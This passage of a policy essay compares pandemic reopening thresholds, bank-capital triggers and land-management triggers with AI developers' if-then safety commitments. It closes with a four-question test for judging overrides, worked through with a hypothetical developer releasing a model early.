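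The White House's reopening criteria also show how a vague criterion helps people who want to pass it. The White House did not specify how to calculate the 14-day trend, so a state could pass or fail depending on the method. Georgia qualified because its test positivity had fallen, although its cases and deaths had not declined steadily. Nebraska's governor, Pete Ricketts, dismissed his state's rising case count as a result of more testing, but test positivity was rising too, which weakened his argument.

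California's tiers give the opposite impression, but the measure behind it is too generous. Over two months in autumn 2020, the state made roughly 500 weekly decisions about its 58 counties and granted only four appeals. By that measure the formula nearly always held, but in most weeks it required nothing new of a county. A fair count would include only the weeks when a rule required something painful, and nobody seems to have made one.

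The officials' own accounts cannot fill this gap. Rohan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had worked in health ministries or related agencies, but none of the politicians who usually had the final say. The interviewees were judging their own systems, which nobody had formally evaluated.

The first premise is therefore true of some thresholds. Several did not hold when a single governor or mayor could change them and keeping them had become burdensome. But California counties rarely won exemptions from the state's weekly formula on appeal, and Germany's law gave officials no discretion. How often thresholds failed to hold overall is unknown.

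### Triggers for banks and public land

Other fields have used triggers for longer. American law requires regulators to take increasingly severe action against a bank as its capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses, shrinks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed this system in *Bank Regulation* (2011). The GAO found that every bank that had failed since 2008 after going through the process because of low capital had cost the federal deposit insurance fund money. Relative to their assets, these banks cost the fund about as much as failed banks that had not gone through it.

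So a legally binding trigger can still achieve little. The GAO repeated in 2024 that the main weakness was using capital as the indicator, because it can fall after other signs of trouble have appeared. However, the comparison covers only banks that failed and leaves out any that the process saved, and regulators told the GAO that the process encouraged banks to raise more capital. If AI developers keep every promise but rely on tests that detect a danger late, their commitments could also achieve little.

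Federal agencies that manage public land in the United States are more like AI developers, because they often write their own triggers. An agency might promise to slow oil drilling if monitoring shows that wildlife is declining. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examines six such cases and finds that the promised monitoring and remedies were often hard to enforce. It also finds that agencies generally tend to seek discretion. In 2005, the US Forest Service made its forest plans "strategic and aspirational" and removed a firm standard for protecting wildlife, arguing that it needed to respond faster to new science.

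Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its policy in 2026, when it replaced some of its commitments with public goals. A court found that the 2005 forest rules had broken several laws and ordered the agency to assess their environmental effects, but no court had ordered Anthropic to keep the commitments it replaced. Schultz and Nie chose their cases to explore how triggers work, so they cannot say how often agencies break trigger-based commitments either.

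### Do developers face similar pressure?

Both groups face pressure from people who stand to lose money. The differences between their situations do not all point the same way.

| Pandemic | AI | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restricted other people | Developers restrict themselves | AI promises are easier to carry out, but also easier to drop |
| Case rates crossed thresholds repeatedly | A model may cross a threshold only once | Fewer occasions to give way, but no practice |
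| Governments could reimpose restrictions | Nobody can recall released weights | Giving way can do more lasting damage |
| Vaccines made old thresholds too strict | Better safeguards might do the same | Some changes will be justified |
| Regions feared losing trade | Developers fear falling behind rivals | AI thresholds are more likely to give way |

Pandemic rules mostly restricted other people, while an AI safety commitment restricts the developer that makes it. A governor who closed restaurants needed thousands of owners to obey, and some counties refused to enforce the rules. A developer that holds back a model needs only its own staff to comply, which makes its promise easier to carry out. But the developer also bears the financial cost of holding the model back and decides whether to keep doing so, and the people it is protecting cannot vote it out.

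After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to think, wrongly, that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. This worked because the sailors had orders to ignore him until the danger had passed, but Anthropic had nobody who could refuse to release it from its promise.

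Outsiders had still relied on the promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly called the policy an "explicit commitment" and had invited him to hold the company to it. Unlike a governor who breaks a promise to voters, the company doesn't have to face these outsiders in an election.

A district's case rate could cross the same threshold several times in a year, which gave officials practice and taught residents whether to believe them. One commenter on Krakovna's post thought that governments had generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus. An AI developer, by contrast, may get only one chance to respond to a particular dangerous ability, and the public may get only that one chance to see what the developer does.

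People grew tired of pandemic restrictions. Rohan and colleagues note that most of the alert systems depended on a strong sense of danger among the public, which faded. An AI developer has to make the difficult decision less often than a government does. But it must then keep the safeguards running on later models, and Anthropic's classifiers were off on one route for eleven months.

It may also be hard to tell when a model crosses a threshold, as it was with Claude Opus 4. METR's policy director, quoted by Zhang and colleagues, worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could have a "frog-boiling effect", in which the danger grows gradually and no single step seems large enough to justify stopping. Karnofsky had accepted a related limit in his Carnegie Endowment primer, which is that if-then commitments suit dangers developers can prevent in advance but may not suit harm that builds up through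 many small incidents.

If a mayor reopened restaurants too soon, the city could close them again, but it could not bring back the people who had died in the meantime. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also reverse a decision. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024 after a problem with the results. But nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them or a thief has copied them.

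Small chances of error then accumulate. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of 12 models over several years, and each decision has an independent 5 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model. The chance of releasing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. A government that wrongly closed or opened restaurants in 5 percent of weeks could correct most of those mistakes within a month.

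This may make developers more careful, and it does not make them more likely to abandon a threshold. But it means that a record of keeping most promises would be good enough for restaurants but not for model weights. Kolt and colleagues' argument for acting early is also strongest here, because by the time better evidence arrives, it may be too late to act on it.

Once California had vaccinated older people, it was right to expect fewer hospitalizations per recorded case. Safeguards could similarly reduce the danger from AI. Karnofsky notes in his primer that tighter control over DNA synthesis, which companies use to make genetic material to order, could make some weapons infeasible to build even with expert advice. A model able to coach a novice would then be less dangerous, and the developer could reasonably raise its threshold. A looser threshold is therefore not in itself a sign of bad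 faith.

Better classifiers reduce the danger from a capable model, but only while they are running and nobody gets around them. That is a reason to release the model with the classifiers, which most policies already allow, but not to treat the model itself as less capable. Outsiders will also find it harder to check how well classifiers work than how well vaccines did. Hospitals could count how many vaccinated people fell seriously ill, while the public mostly has to rely on a developer's own tests of its safeguards.

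A town that closes its restaurants may lose diners to the next town for a few weeks, but most will come back, whereas an AI developer that falls behind can lose customers, staff and investors for much longer. The town also keeps much of the benefit of closing, because its own residents stay out of hospital, while a developer whose caution prevents a biological attack bears all the losses from that caution and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

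*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this pressure mathematically. Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety work can handle. Under some conditions, including one on how heavily the firms discount the future, the only equilibrium is for both to race at full speed for ever. Neither can do better by slowing down alone, even though both may be worse off than if they had slowed down together. The model assumes that development has no direct cost, but real training runs are expensive, so a real firm saves some money by slowing down.

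*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly argues that rivals can undercut a laboratory by spending less on safety, and that when one laboratory lowers its standards, others have a reason to follow. This competitive pressure is probably the largest difference between pandemics and AI, and it makes AI thresholds look weaker than pandemic ones. But laboratories do not always yield to it. Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026 while its rivals carried on, although it chose the length of the delay itself.

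### How far the conclusion follows

A developer can back away from a threshold only if it has promised to do something it would rather avoid when the threshold is crossed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they would halt development when their safeguards were inadequate. The best four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. A developer with such a policy can carry on without breaking its word, so counting broken promises would make it look more reliable than a company that promised more and fell short.

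The developers' record so far is also better than the argument predicts, since Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards each time they thought a model might have crossed a biological or cyber threshold. But those safeguards were manageable, and New York City's limit also looked easy to keep for the first three months, so this record may not show what developers would do if a commitment became hard to keep.

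The analogy therefore gives a reason to expect developers to depart from a threshold in one kind of case, where keeping it would mean losing an important product and the developer alone can change the rule. We cannot use the analogy to estimate how likely this is, because nobody knows how often officials departed from pandemic thresholds, and AI developers face different pressures. It also does not show that departing from a threshold would be wrong, since some pandemic officials had good reasons for doing so.

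### A test for telling a justified override from a convenient one

Nearly everyone who departed from a pandemic threshold gave a reason, so having one is not enough. Four questions help:

- **Is there new evidence about the danger?** The decision-maker must have learned something since setting the threshold. The news that a rival is about to release a model doesn't count, because it changes the cost of waiting and not the danger of the developer's own model.
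- **Did the decision-maker publish this kind of reason beforehand?** Nobody can foresee every fact. But New York City could have said in July 2020 that low infection rates inside schools would be grounds for keeping them open.
- **Does the person deciding stand to gain?** Elected officials nearly always do, and so do chief executives. Anthropic promises that outside reviewers of certain Risk Reports will have no major conflicts of interest, but they examine the company's reasoning and cannot stop a release.
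- **Would the same evidence have counted in the other direction?** If faulty data can excuse a developer from adding a safeguard, faulty data must also be able to stop it from removing one.

An honest override can still fail the second question. The mayor who kept restaurants open during a prison outbreak had a good reason that the town council had not thought of. A mayor can limit such an exception to a week and ask someone else to review it before extending it. A developer can do the same with a model it runs itself, but not with a model whose weights it publishes, because it cannot recall them after a week.

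Suppose a developer called Larkfield has promised that if a model at least doubles novices' success at a harmless laboratory stand-in for making a pathogen, it will withhold the model until outside testers have spent four weeks trying and failing to break its safeguards. In a trial, 12 of 60 novices succeed with the model's help and 5 of 60 succeed without it. That is 2.4 times as many, so the four weeks of testing begin.

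After one week, Larkfield's chief executive learns that a rival will release a similar model on Friday. She orders an immediate release as a single exception and leaves the threshold unchanged. Her stated reason is that 6 people in the group with the model had once taken a laboratory course, and 4 of them succeeded. Without those 6, the group's success rate falls to 8 out of 54, or 14.8 percent, which is only 1.8 times the other group's 8.3 percent.

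The laboratory course is new evidence, and it matters because the promise concerns novices. But Larkfield's published plan for the trial excluded only people with biology degrees, and it did not mention shorter courses or the possibility of the company setting a result aside. The chief executive also gains from the release.

The fourth question weakens her argument most, because she had checked only one group. Six people in the other group had also taken a similar course, and 2 of them had succeeded. Excluding everyone who took a course, 8 of 54 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 54 without it, a ratio of 2.7. The correction she used to excuse the release makes the model look more dangerous when applied to both groups. The numbers are small enough for chance to have a large effect, which is a reason to finish the outside tests.

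Larkfield could have made a defensible exception. Suppose its policy had said from the start that an independent panel could waive the remaining weeks if an audit of both groups showed that the trial had recruited the wrong people. Suppose the panel had also once used such an audit to delay an earlier model that had seemed to pass. If the panel now found a corrected ratio of 1.2 in a trial large enough to trust, it could let Larkfield release the current model three weeks early and publish the figures the same day.
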